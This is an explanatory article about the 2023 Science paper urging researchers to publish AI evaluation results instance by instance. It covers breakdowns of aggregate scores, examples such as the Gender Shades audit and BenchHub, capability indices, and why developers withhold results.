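# "Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI": the 2023 Science paper on publishing test results instance by instance

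## What the paper proposed and who wrote it

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* is an article by Ryan Burnell, Wout Schellaert and fourteen colleagues about how researchers test artificial intelligence systems and publish the results. *Science* released it online on 13 April 2023 and published it in the next day's issue (volume 380, pages 136–138). It ran as a policy forum, a format for short pieces that address policy-makers as well as scientists. The article uses cases that other researchers had already published, with no new experiments, and sets out guidelines for better testing and reporting.

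### How an AI evaluation works

Developers test an AI system on one or more tasks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that many groups use to compare their systems. Each task consists of many instances, which are individual questions, images or problems. The testers usually score the system on every instance and then average the scores.

Suppose a developer trains a program to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones in photographs, then tests it on 200 photographs, each of which is called an instance. The program scores 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. It gets 180 right, so the developer reports an accuracy of 90%. This is an aggregate score, a single number that summarises performance over many instances. If the benchmark has a second task, such as naming the species, and the program scores 50% on it, a leaderboard might aggregate further by averaging the two scores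 and showing 70%.

The 90% comes from a file with 200 rows, each giving the program's answer to one photograph and the score for that answer. These rows are the instance-level results. Suppose someone has also recorded whether each photograph was well lit or dim. Lighting is then an annotated feature, a recorded property of an instance that may affect performance. Anyone with both the rows and the lighting records can work out a breakdown, which reports performance separately for groups of instances that share a feature. Perhaps the program got 147 of the 150 well-lit photographs right (98%) but only 33 of the 50 dim ones (66%). A rival program might get 135 and 45 right, which is 90% in each group. The two have the same aggregate score, but the rival is the better choice for someone who picks mushrooms at dusk.

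Depending on the system, testers may score it on whether its answer was right, how quickly it finished, how good its output was, or how much reward it collected. Reward is the running total of points that many game-playing and robotic systems learn to increase.

Burnell and colleagues object to this routine because aggregate scores make it hard to predict how a system will perform in a particular situation, and because researchers rarely release the instance-level results that others would need to examine performance in more detail. They cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. They worry most about high-stakes uses such as driving and medical diagnosis. Anthony Cohn, one of the sixteen authors, said in the University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI* (2023) that people "could end up trusting a system when they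 shouldn't."

### The four guidelines

The core of the article is a box of four guidelines for researchers and organisations. In paraphrase:

1. Wherever possible, report performance in breakdowns, using features that researchers either expect to affect performance or have already shown to affect it. Explain clearly how the scores were aggregated, and describe the analyses that went into exploring the system's performance.
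2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities and to vary the important features of the problem systematically. Annotate the instances so that others can do detailed analyses.
3. Release all recorded results for each system on each instance, in supplementary material or a public repository. These may include success or failure, response time, cumulative reward, and a full or partial trace of what the system did. Where developers tuned a system or tested it repeatedly on different divisions of the data, they should ideally report each run and each division separately.
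4. Release information about each test instance, including the correct label and all its annotated features.

These proposals depend on one another. A file of scores for the mushroom program would show that it failed on photograph 57, but a reader would need the information about the instances to learn that the photograph was dim. Even full reporting can't provide a breakdown by lighting if nobody took any photographs in the dark. Burnell and colleagues therefore tie changes in reporting to changes in how researchers build benchmarks. Researchers usually gather a large dataset and set aside a random part of it for testing, so the test is likely to have the same gaps as the dataset. Burnell and colleagues would prefer tasks that target a particular concept or ability, with instances that cover the problem systematically. They mention that it might help to have a program generate instances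 to a specification, and to search deliberately for instances that systems get wrong.

"Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI" treats annotation as desirable but not as a condition of release. It argues that even unannotated instance-level results are useful, as long as outsiders can get the test data and extract features themselves.

The authors concede that breaking results down by feature has drawbacks. Annotating instances is laborious, choosing the right features takes expertise, and dividing the data into small groups invites false discoveries. For example, if a researcher checks twenty features that make no difference, using the customary 5% threshold for each, the chance that at least one will seem to matter is about 64% (assuming the checks are independent). The article's remedies are standard in statistics: using a large and varied set of instances, correcting for the number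 of comparisons, and naming the important features in advance where possible.

For a method of breaking down results, the article cites *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022), which five of the article's authors had presented with a sixth researcher at IJCAI, a major AI conference. *Not a Number* re-examined results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which software agents faced problems adapted from research on animal intelligence in a simulated three-dimensional arena. It covered 68 agents and 99 of the simplest problems, in which an agent only had to reach a reward in the open. The researchers annotated each problem with three features that should matter (the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind) and two that should not (its colour, and whether it was to the left or right). They then plotted each agent's success rate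 on a grid, with one feature along each side. Juohmaru and Sparklemotion had similar overall success rates, but Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, and its limits were predictable, while Sparklemotion's successes and failures showed little visible pattern.

They also tested whether the features helped with prediction, using three quarters of the results to forecast the rest. Forecasts from each agent's own average were wrong 33.6% of the time. A statistical model that used the agent's identity and all the features was wrong 19.7% of the time, and one that used only the three relevant features did almost as well, at 20.6%. The gain looks smaller when measured by mean squared error, which takes account of how confident a forecast was and fell from 17.6% to 14.8%. The held-back results came from the same competition, so the experiment doesn't show how well such forecasts would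 work in a new setting. It gives the first complaint some numerical support, on a small and simple set of problems.

### What the authors ask, and of whom

Most of the requests in the *Science* article concern academic publishing. Researchers should publish breakdowns wherever possible, and reviewers and editors should ask for them when they are missing. Conferences, where much AI research first appears, could relax the page limits that leave no room for detailed results. Journals and conferences could add instance-level results to their reporting guidelines. To reward the extra work, Burnell and colleagues suggest giving each set of results a unique identifier, so that anyone who reuses the data can cite it and credit the people who produced it. They also want the field to "reckon with" the harm that leaderboards and competitions may do to evaluation, but do not say what should replace them.

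Funding agencies could make the release of instance-level results a condition of a grant. The authors use softer language about companies. They recommend that private organisations "consider" adding guidelines on breakdowns and aggregation to their own evaluation practices, and they suggest encouraging companies to share instance-level results whenever a preprint or press release reports an evaluation. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author, acknowledged in a Santa Fe Institute summary that better publication practices cannot do everything because so much AI development happens in industry. She raised the possibility of regulatory approval, like the approval the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medical products, but the article does not propose this.

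"Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI" advises policy-makers to keep breakdowns of results in mind when writing guidelines or safety standards, and gives the example of MINIMAR (Minimum Information for Medical AI Reporting), a reporting standard for AI in health care proposed by Hernandez-Boussard, Bozkurt and colleagues (2020). MINIMAR covers the study population and setting, the patients' demographic characteristics, the design of the model, and its evaluation. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues illustrate it with a system for predicting pain after surgery, whose patients were 69.0% White and 3.1% Black. A research team that follows the standard has to disclose who was in the data. But the standard asks only for overall performance metrics, so a team could comply without revealing whether its predictions were worse for Black patients.

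Burnell and colleagues suggest closing that gap by adding two items to MINIMAR, an explanation of aggregation decisions and breakdowns of performance across features of the problem. There is little sign that this suggestion was adopted. *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* (2025), a review of medical AI systems that look up documents before they answer, graded studies against MINIMAR using 21 reporting features. That is the same number as in the 2020 checklist, which does not include performance by patient group.

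The authors grant that aggregate scores show performance at a glance and make systems easy to compare. They ask for breakdowns "instead of, or alongside" these scores, so they are not calling for averages to be abolished. How much detail is worthwhile depends on the context, and developers should weigh the cost of the analysis against the possible consequences of a failure. The authors also accept that privacy or practical constraints will sometimes rule out releasing instance-level results, though they expect release to be possible in most cases. They offer no test for what counts as a practical constraint, so a reluctant company has a good deal of room to justify withholding its results.

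The article also does not address some problems with evaluation. Burnell (2023) listed a few of them that July in a plain-language summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Researchers lacked robust tests of the complex cognitive abilities that new systems seemed to have, and benchmarks were going out of date faster and faster, partly because of contamination. Contamination is the presence of test instances in a system's training data, which can inflate the system's score. It matters for the article's proposals because publishing test instances can make it worse.

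### The authors and their funding

Five of the sixteen authors gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, as an affiliation: Burnell, John Burden, Danaja Rutar, Lucy Cheke and José Hernández-Orallo. All five have belonged to its Kinds of Intelligence programme, which compares the minds of humans, other animals and machines. The Centre's page *Kinds of intelligence* lists the first four and another co-author, Murray Shanahan, whose affiliations on the article were DeepMind and Imperial College London. An earlier list from the University of Cambridge includes Hernández-Orallo.

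The proposals reflect the programme's background in psychology. Cheke, its director in 2022, had spent years testing learning and memory in animals and children, and her OECD profile describes an emphasis on "pattern, rather than sum, of performance." A psychologist who gives someone a battery of tests wants to know whether the trouble lies in memory or in planning, which she can't learn from a total score.

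Hernández-Orallo also belonged to the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at the Universitat Politècnica de València, as did Schellaert and Fernando Martínez-Plumed. Joel Leibo was at DeepMind and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein at Google. Including Shanahan, three authors worked for AI developers, all under the same parent company. The others were Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT, Tomer Ullman of Harvard, Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, Douwe Kiela of Stanford, Cohn of Leeds and the Alan Turing Institute, and Ellen Voorhees, retired from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

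The institutions are varied, but most of these people had already been involved in a workshop on the same question, held in Vienna in July 2022. It set out to challenge the practice of judging AI systems by aggregate scores. All nine organisers named by Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and colleagues (2022) in *Preface for the IJCAI-22 Workshop on AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics (EBeM)* went on to sign the *Science* article. Voorhees, Leibo and Mitchell had reviewed submissions for the workshop, and its website, *AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics*, lists Shanahan and Cohn among the participants in its panels and sessions. Only Kiela and Sohl-Dickstein appear in neither source. The article is best read as the position of a group that already opposed relying on aggregate scores, and less as a verdict from the field at large. The website also lists Lama Ahmad of OpenAI as a panellist, and the article's acknowledgements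 thank an L. Ahmad for discussions about the need for instance-level results from large general-purpose models.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, provided part of the money through a project called RECoG-AI (Robust Evaluation of Cognitive Capabilities and Generality in Artificial Intelligence). According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *RECOG-AI*, the project ran from 2021 to 2023 and had three strands: a framework for testing AI systems for well-defined cognitive capabilities, a way of reinterpreting existing benchmarks in terms of those capabilities, and a new benchmark built on the Animal-AI arena. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported Hernández-Orallo and Burden. Its grant was probably the $220,000 award listed in the institute's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence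 and Their Associated Risks* (2023), for work on how the generality of AI systems relates to their dangers. The DARPA and Future of Life Institute grants had also paid for *Not a Number*. Spanish, Valencian and European Union funds supported the authors in Valencia.

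## What an average score hides

Burnell and colleagues show how little we can learn about particular cases from an aggregate score. Their main example is a program that classified faces as male or female. It was right 90% of the time, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

### The face classifier

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the people into lighter- and darker-skinned groups using a six-point scale from dermatology. Then they ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a company based in China. The error rates were:

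| | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (approximate for groups) | 1,270 | 271 | 318 | 296 | 385 |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The system in the *Science* article is therefore Face++. In his plain-language summary that July, Burnell put IBM's 34.7% error rate for darker-skinned women next to Face++'s 90% and 0.8%. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, and may come from the abstract of *Gender Shades*, which gives the highest error rate for each group across all three systems.

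Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people and 4.7% of lighter-skinned people, but it did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. A breakdown by skin color alone would have wrongly suggested that it struggled with darker faces in general. Each figure in a breakdown is still an average, so it can mislead in the same way as the overall score.

Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poor photographs could explain the result, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. The South African portraits were of comparable quality to the European ones and covered the widest range of skin types. On those 437 people, Face++ made no mistakes with anyone lighter-skinned but misclassified 36.0% of the darker-skinned women, so photo quality can't be the whole explanation. Skin colour may not be the whole explanation either, and the breakdown can't settle the cause, because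 darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

An aggregate score also depends on who is in the test. Face++ classified darker-skinned women correctly 65.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 99.2% of the time. On a test made up of only these two groups in equal numbers, it would score about 82%. If nine in ten were lighter-skinned men, the same system would score about 96%.

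Real benchmarks differ by nearly as much. In IJB-A, a face benchmark from the US government, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. If Face++ had kept its error rate for each group, it would have scored about 97% on that mix. The same calculation for the parliamentarians gives about 91%, close to the reported 90.0%.

These systems are long out of date. According to *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up that retested them in August 2018, all three companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. This is decent evidence for Burnell and colleagues' claim that breaking down results helps developers find and fix weaknesses, although the bad publicity may have helped as much as the data.

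### Concepts, tasks and unintended cues

A breakdown can also group test problems by concept. Burnell and colleagues (including Mitchell) cite work by Odouard and Mitchell (2022) on a spatial reasoning benchmark that varied the concepts involved. Systems did much worse on problems about a "boundary" than on problems about "top" or "bottom". An average over all the problems would have made the systems look moderately good at spatial reasoning and hidden their particular trouble with boundaries.

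Averaging across tasks also requires deciding how much each task should count. BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, has over 200 tasks, and its leaderboard combined them into one score. A simple average gives a task about understanding sports the same weight as a task about causal reasoning. With 200 tasks, a model that doubled its causal reasoning score from 40% to 80% would gain only 0.2 points overall, and an equal drop in its sports score would cancel that gain. Few people would choose those weights on purpose. Burnell and colleagues object that researchers seldom explain such choices or consider them carefully.

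Sometimes a system gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Researchers call this the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Burnell and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that was excellent at recognising categories such as ships and horses, but relied on backgrounds and on watermarks that named the picture's source. If the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, they carry the same watermarks and the score stays high. Reporting the result for each picture would help only if some pictures lacked the watermark and someone compared them with the rest. The problem is therefore partly in the test, and better reporting alone would not fix it.

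The article's medical example has no obvious feature to break results down by. An AI system was better overall than six radiologists at breast cancer screening, but it missed several cancers that all six had caught, and the researchers could not easily explain why. The overall scores alone would suggest replacing the radiologists, but the case-by-case comparison suggests using both. If a radiologist and a program each missed the same 10 cancers out of 100, a second reading by the program would find no more cancers, but if they missed 10 different ones, together they would catch all 100. Their averages would be the same either way, so a hospital would need the instance-level results to know whether a second reading would help.

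### The same problem in language models

When the article came out, the best-known aggregate score in AI was probably GPT-4's result on a simulated bar exam, which put it in the top 10% of test takers. Burnell told VentureBeat that this was not enough information to decide whether to use the model in legal work. OpenAI's report did not detail which questions the model had failed. If those questions concerned an important topic, or one that comes up often in practice, a lawyer might not want to rely on the model. A percentile also depends on how well other people did, so it measures the model's performance less directly than a percentage does.

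That was an argument about what the missing data might show. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (first released in 2025 and since revised) provides some evidence about language models in general. It describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks with about 839,000 instances. The BenchHub researchers trained a small language model to label every instance by subject, skill (knowledge, reasoning, or values) and whether it concerned a specific culture. In checks against trusted labels, the model was right about 87% of the time on subject, 97% on skill and 99% on culture.

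They then tested 15 language models on about 33,000 English instances and compared pairs whose overall accuracies were within five points of each other. The median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points. But when they averaged each pair's absolute differences across skill categories, the median was 5.02 points, and across subjects it was 4.70. For example, if one model is five points better at reasoning and its rival is five points better at factual knowledge, they will tie on a test with equal amounts of each.

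Some of that gap must be noise, because ignoring the sign makes chance differences add up instead of cancelling. But with 33,000 instances and only three skill categories, noise is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

The mix of questions also affected scores. The researchers repeatedly drew tests of 1,000 questions in four ways, two of which copied the subject mix of Chatbot Arena and MixEval, both popular measures of general ability. Humanities and social science make up about a quarter of Chatbot Arena and more than half of MixEval. A typical model's accuracy moved by 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean, depending on the method. When the researchers assembled a test for a legal chatbot, the top two models swapped places.

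These effects are much milder than the one in the face audit. When the questions changed from science to art and sports, 29.5% of model pairs swapped order, compared with the roughly half expected if the two rankings had been unrelated. For these models, the average is a fair guide to which one is better overall, but it reveals little about each model's strengths. The BenchHub researchers call aggregate scores "vital" for tracking progress.

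### The trouble with small groups

The main statistical objection to breakdowns is that scores for small groups are unreliable. For a system with accuracy *p* on *n* instances, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 90% accuracy, that is about ±2 percentage points on 1,000 instances and about ±12 on 25. A system that is equally accurate on every group could easily score 80% or 100% on a group of 25 by chance.

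The groups in *Gender Shades* vary in size, so some of their error rates are more reliable than others. Face++ had a 34.5% error rate on about 271 darker-skinned women. The margin of error is about six points, so chance can't explain the gap between that rate and the 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. But the perfect score on lighter-skinned women from South Africa comes from about 27 people. A system that gets one face in ten wrong would classify 27 faces without a mistake about 6% of the time.

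Groups also shrink quickly as features are combined. Two yes-or-no features make four groups, but ten make 1,024, which is more than the number of instances in many benchmarks. Checking more groups makes false alarms more likely, as with the twenty irrelevant features in the earlier example.

The remedies that Burnell and colleagues recommend do work, but each has a price:

- **More instances.** Getting the margin down to two points at 90% accuracy takes about 860 instances per group. Twenty separate groups would need over 17,000.
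- **Correcting for the number of comparisons.** The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each then has to pass at 0.25%, and the overall chance of a false alarm drops from 64% to about 5%. However, a gap has to be about half as large again before it counts, so real failures are easier to miss. The BenchHub researchers used a less strict method that limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.
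- **Choosing the features in advance.** This prevents a researcher from hunting through the data for something that looks interesting. It also rules out failures that nobody expected, like the missed cancers. Burnell and colleagues suggest using statistical models to search for features that predict performance, but a feature found in that way needs fresh data to confirm it.

Annotating instances takes work and can introduce errors. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark of 1,270 portraits because existing ones had too few darker-skinned women, then used three annotators and a dermatologist to label it. BenchHub's automatic labelling takes far less work per instance but gets about one subject label in eight wrong. The BenchHub researchers also merged categories with fewer than 80 examples into a miscellaneous group, which is statistically sensible but could hide a rare kind of failure.

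The objection doesn't make the overall average a better guide to a small group. If a benchmark contains only 25 dim photographs, its users can't learn much about how the system handles dim photographs, even if the margin of error on the total is narrow. The objection does show that a breakdown should include the size of each group and a margin of error. Releasing the instance-level results would let others calculate both.

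### What averages are good for

Aggregate scores are needed for questions about overall ability. For example, measuring how fast AI is improving requires comparing models released years apart, and a list of each model's strengths and weaknesses doesn't show a trend.

Single benchmarks are bad at this too, because they wear out. An old model scores near zero on a hard new test, and a new model scores near 100% on an easy old one, so neither test can measure the distance between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that

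expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model has to be tested on every benchmark, as long as enough benchmarks have models in common to link the easy ones to the hard ones.

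The combined score predicts something outside the data used to make it, which is one sign that it is meaningful. Ho and colleagues compared it with estimates of the longest task each model can handle, measured by how long the task takes a human. The combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length. For individual benchmarks with enough data to check, the median was 62%. This is good evidence that averaging can reveal a real general factor. But task length is another summary of overall ability, so the result doesn't help someone who wants to know about a particular case.

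The research organisation Epoch AI also uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone paper and some of its staff co-wrote it, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as independent. The index combines 41 benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current version also gives a range of plausible values for each model. It includes an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

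In late 2026 people use the index mainly to compare leading models and judge the pace of progress. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend. Developers may be using the method too. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of second-hand notes, describes an internal version, covering about 300 models, that Anthropic uses to check whether progress has sped up.

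That check could matter a great deal for safety, and no breakdown by topic could replace it, but it is not yet very reliable. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of runs where nothing had changed.

Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" can't capture capability, and they found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that models can rank differently on these indices than they do overall. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and scored a record 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software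 engineering by 164 to 167. A software company that chose by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for software engineering. Epoch AI, which publishes one of the field's most prominent aggregate scores, has in effect adopted Burnell and colleagues' proposal to report breakdowns alongside aggregates, at the level of whole subjects.

The index still uses each model's average score on each benchmark, which causes a problem that Ho and colleagues acknowledge. If someone randomly split a benchmark of 1,000 questions into two benchmarks of 500, each model would have two scores instead of one, so the same questions and answers would count for about twice as much. Fitting the equation to individual questions would avoid this, and Ho and colleagues call it a promising direction. They used averages because results on individual questions were not available for many benchmarks.

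## How rarely results are shared, and the reasons for withholding them

The gaps in Ho and colleagues' data are part of a wider problem. Burnell and colleagues say researchers rarely release instance-level results, but their only evidence is that just 4% of papers at top AI venues "fully report the evaluation results." That statistic is out of date and covers very little work by AI companies, though they are probably still right that release is rare.

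### Where the 4% comes from

Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, surveyed how well AI researchers document their experiments. They took 100 papers from each of four leading AI conferences (IJCAI 2013 and 2016, and AAAI 2014 and 2016). Of the 400 papers, 325 reported experiments and the rest were theoretical. For each of the 325, they recorded, among other things, whether the authors had shared their code, test data and results.

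The published article says only that "few papers" provided results, and shows the share in a chart. *Research method in AI* (Kjensmo, 2017), the master's thesis behind the survey, gives the number as 12 out of 325 papers, or 3.7%.

| Conference | Papers with experiments | Papers that shared results |
|---|---|---|
| IJCAI 2013 | 71 | 0 |
| AAAI 2014 | 85 | 2 |
| AAAI 2016 | 85 | 2 |
| IJCAI 2016 | 84 | 8 |

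At least half of the 2013 IJCAI sample came from a single track on software agents, so the two years aren't strictly comparable and the rise at IJCAI may not reflect progress. AAAI showed no change. With only 12 positive cases, the true share across the four conferences was probably between 2% and 6%.

Gundersen and Kjensmo used "results" to mean the actual output of an experiment, "such as the classes or decisions made", which is close to what Burnell and colleagues mean by instance-level results. Kjensmo looked up any supplementary material that a paper mentioned and recorded a yes if it included results data. The survey did not measure whether the data were complete, so "fully report" is stronger than the evidence supports, and fewer than 4% of the papers may have met the standard in the *Science* article. However, IJCAI did not accept supplementary material and discouraged links to it,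 so some authors may have released results without mentioning them in their papers.

The papers were seven to ten years old when the *Science* article appeared, although it calls the analysis "recent". Ten of the 325 came entirely from industry, and one of those ten shared its results.

### More recent evidence

Researchers have become much more likely to share code and data since then. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers that five leading AI conferences published between 2014 and 2024. Among papers with experiments, the share with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

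Coakley and colleagues did not measure whether the 4% has risen too. They tracked seven things: code, datasets, how the data was divided, pseudocode, hardware, software and the set-up of the experiment. They considered tracking the release of results as well, but the earlier survey had only 12 positive cases, too few to check whether the language model could recognise one.

The trial on those older papers illustrates the problem with aggregate scores. The language model was 96.7% accurate at judging whether a paper had shared its results, but a program that always answered "no" would have done about as well. The model scored only 30.8% on F1, a measure that gives no credit for correct "no" answers.

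Outsiders can use open code and data to recreate instance-level results by rerunning the test, if they can get the model and afford the computing. With a closed model, they have to pay the company for every answer, and if the company has withdrawn the model, they can't run the test at all. VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks* reported in 2023 that testing systems such as GPT-4 was becoming prohibitively expensive.

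A second run may also give a different score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on the same benchmark. The testers had used different evaluation harnesses, the software that runs a benchmark on a model and records the results. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised a model's score on a set of maths problems from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule for picking the final answer out of the model's output. Anyone with the original outputs could apply both rules and see what caused such a gap.

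Singh also provides a recent count of how often developers release such data, but only for claims about compressed language models. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, then often announce that the compressed version is as good as the original because its average score has barely changed. Singh audited 16 of these claims from research papers, model documentation and software vendors. None came with instance-level results for the tasks it relied on, although three came with such results for other tasks. The sample is small, and even if 15% of all such claims came with the relevant results, about 7% of random samples of 16 would contain none that did.

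The missing data would have been useful. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model differed in accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 maths problems. But on 17.66% of the problems, one version was right and the other was wrong. These differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out in the overall scores.

There seems to be no comparable count for the evaluations that leading AI companies now publish with new models. Batzner and colleagues write that standardised instance-level data is rare, and Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, agree that developers and researchers rarely share it. Neither group gives a percentage, but both are building public collections of such data, so they have reason to know. The second claim in the *Science* article therefore looks right.

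### Effort, embarrassment and privacy

One reason researchers withhold results is that releasing them takes work. Someone has to clean the files, document them and keep them available, and Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers have had few incentives to do this. Kjensmo cites an earlier survey of researchers at a machine learning conference, whose prominent reasons for not sharing code or data included the time needed to clean it up and document it, and the worry that other people would use it without citing them.

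Jiang and colleagues reply that the tester has already done the expensive part, which is collecting the model's answers in order to score them. The remaining work is mostly converting the files to a standard format, checking them and uploading them, and shared software can do some of that. This is a good answer for a single set of results, but they concede that a large public collection also needs storage, coordination and steady funding.

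Burnell and colleagues cite HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) as an example of successful release. Its developers published instance-level results for a variety of models on all of its tasks, which shows that release is technically feasible even for a large and varied benchmark. HELM is weaker evidence that researchers are willing to release such results, because its developers were testing other people's models and had little to lose if the results exposed a flaw.

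Researchers who test their own systems have more to lose by sharing results. Burnell and colleagues report that many fear later analyses will find flaws or biases in their systems, or that rivals will "scoop" them by publishing a discovery from their data first. Two fairly simple remedies for scooping are citable datasets, which would give the original team some credit, and a short delay before release, which would give them the first chance to analyse the data.

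The fear of exposing flaws is harder to address, because finding flaws is one of the main purposes of releasing results. Burnell and colleagues call more detailed reporting a "win-win" for developers and the wider community, since developers can fix the weaknesses it reveals. That may be true for the field, but a researcher whose system has an embarrassing weakness could still benefit from withholding the results. If release is voluntary, researchers are least likely to publish the results that most need scrutiny.

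This is an argument for releasing results by default. Coakley and colleagues propose requiring authors who can't share their code or data to explain why, and the same rule could cover results. Readers could then be more sceptical of a paper that gave no good reason.

Conference guidelines may do little to get more results released. Burnell and colleagues hoped that changes to reporting guidelines would encourage release. Coakley and colleagues tested a similar idea by checking whether documentation improved faster after conferences introduced reproducibility checklists or guidelines. Across seven kinds of documentation at five conferences, improvement sped up in only 15 of 35 cases, which is no better than chance. Descriptions of hardware were the exception, improving faster at all five conferences. Describing hardware usually takes a sentence or two, so researchers may have complied where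 it was easy. Releasing a well-documented file of results is much more work, and a funder that made it a condition of a grant would put more pressure on researchers than a checklist does.

Privacy is a better reason for withholding results, but it applies to fewer cases. Burnell and colleagues point out that psychology and medicine have made progress on sharing data despite considerable privacy problems. Coakley and colleagues report that 91% of papers with experiments used at least one open dataset in 2024, so confidentiality can't explain most of the missing results.

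Even when data are confidential, it may be possible to release part of the results. A hospital could publish whether a program was right about each scan without publishing the scans. It would have to be careful with the annotated features, because age and a rare diagnosis might be enough to identify a patient. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving access only to researchers who register and agree to terms of use, but note that registration doesn't remove the legal restrictions on the data.

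### Commercial secrecy

Burnell told VentureBeat that companies such as OpenAI were moving from scientific research to product development. They believed they had to keep the details of how they built and trained their models secret to stay competitive, and he said, "I don't think they are wrong about that." But he warned that the same culture would encourage companies to hide their models' failures and cherry-pick flattering results.

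Protecting training methods is a weak reason for withholding test results. A list of the legal questions a model got wrong would not reveal how the company trained it. A large file of the model's full answers is more sensitive, because a rival could use it to train an imitation, but the company could release the score for each answer without the answers themselves.

Neither kind of release would remove the commercial incentive to hide failures, so encouragement alone is unlikely to be enough. In the interview, Burnell went further than the *Science* article, saying that independent groups need access to the models to test them properly and that regulation is probably "an important piece of the puzzle".

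Published papers may give too favourable an impression of how open companies are. Coakley and colleagues found no statistically significant overall difference in how well academic and industry-affiliated papers documented their work, and industry-affiliated papers have been slightly ahead since 2018. But the share of papers with an industry author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now mainly publish work that resembles academic research and hold back the work closest to their products. If so, surveys of conference papers miss the evaluations that matter most to the people who use those products.

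### Contamination and secret tests

Contamination is the hardest objection to answer, because published test questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. Many benchmark designers keep their questions secret for this reason, but Burnell and colleagues recommend in their fourth guideline in the *Science* article that researchers release details of every test instance. They do not discuss this conflict.

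*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, is a current example. Its designers publish every model's scores on a public leaderboard but withhold the test sentences, their intended meanings and the scoring guidance. To show what the test is like, they release about ten to twenty grammar examples per language that they wrote but never used in the live test. They consider this the right trade-off for a benchmark that has to stay useful as models improve. The secrecy is imperfect, because testing a company's model usually means sending it the questions, and for some models the designers do this under the company's standard terms.

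The objection is much weaker when a benchmark's questions are already public. Publishing a model's answers may put a few more copies of the questions on the web, but it does not reveal any unpublished ones.

For a secret test, the risk of contamination depends on whether the testers release scores, outputs or questions. A file of scores might record only that the model got question 57 wrong. This carries almost no risk, and it is enough to compare two models question by question, as Singh did. If the testers add labels such as "contract law, difficult", outsiders can also break down the results by topic or difficulty, though they have to trust that the labels and the marking are correct.

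Publishing a model's outputs lets outsiders check more of the marking and see what kind of mistake the model made, but it also carries more risk of revealing the test questions. A single letter from a multiple-choice test reveals little without the question, but a long written answer often repeats or paraphrases the question.

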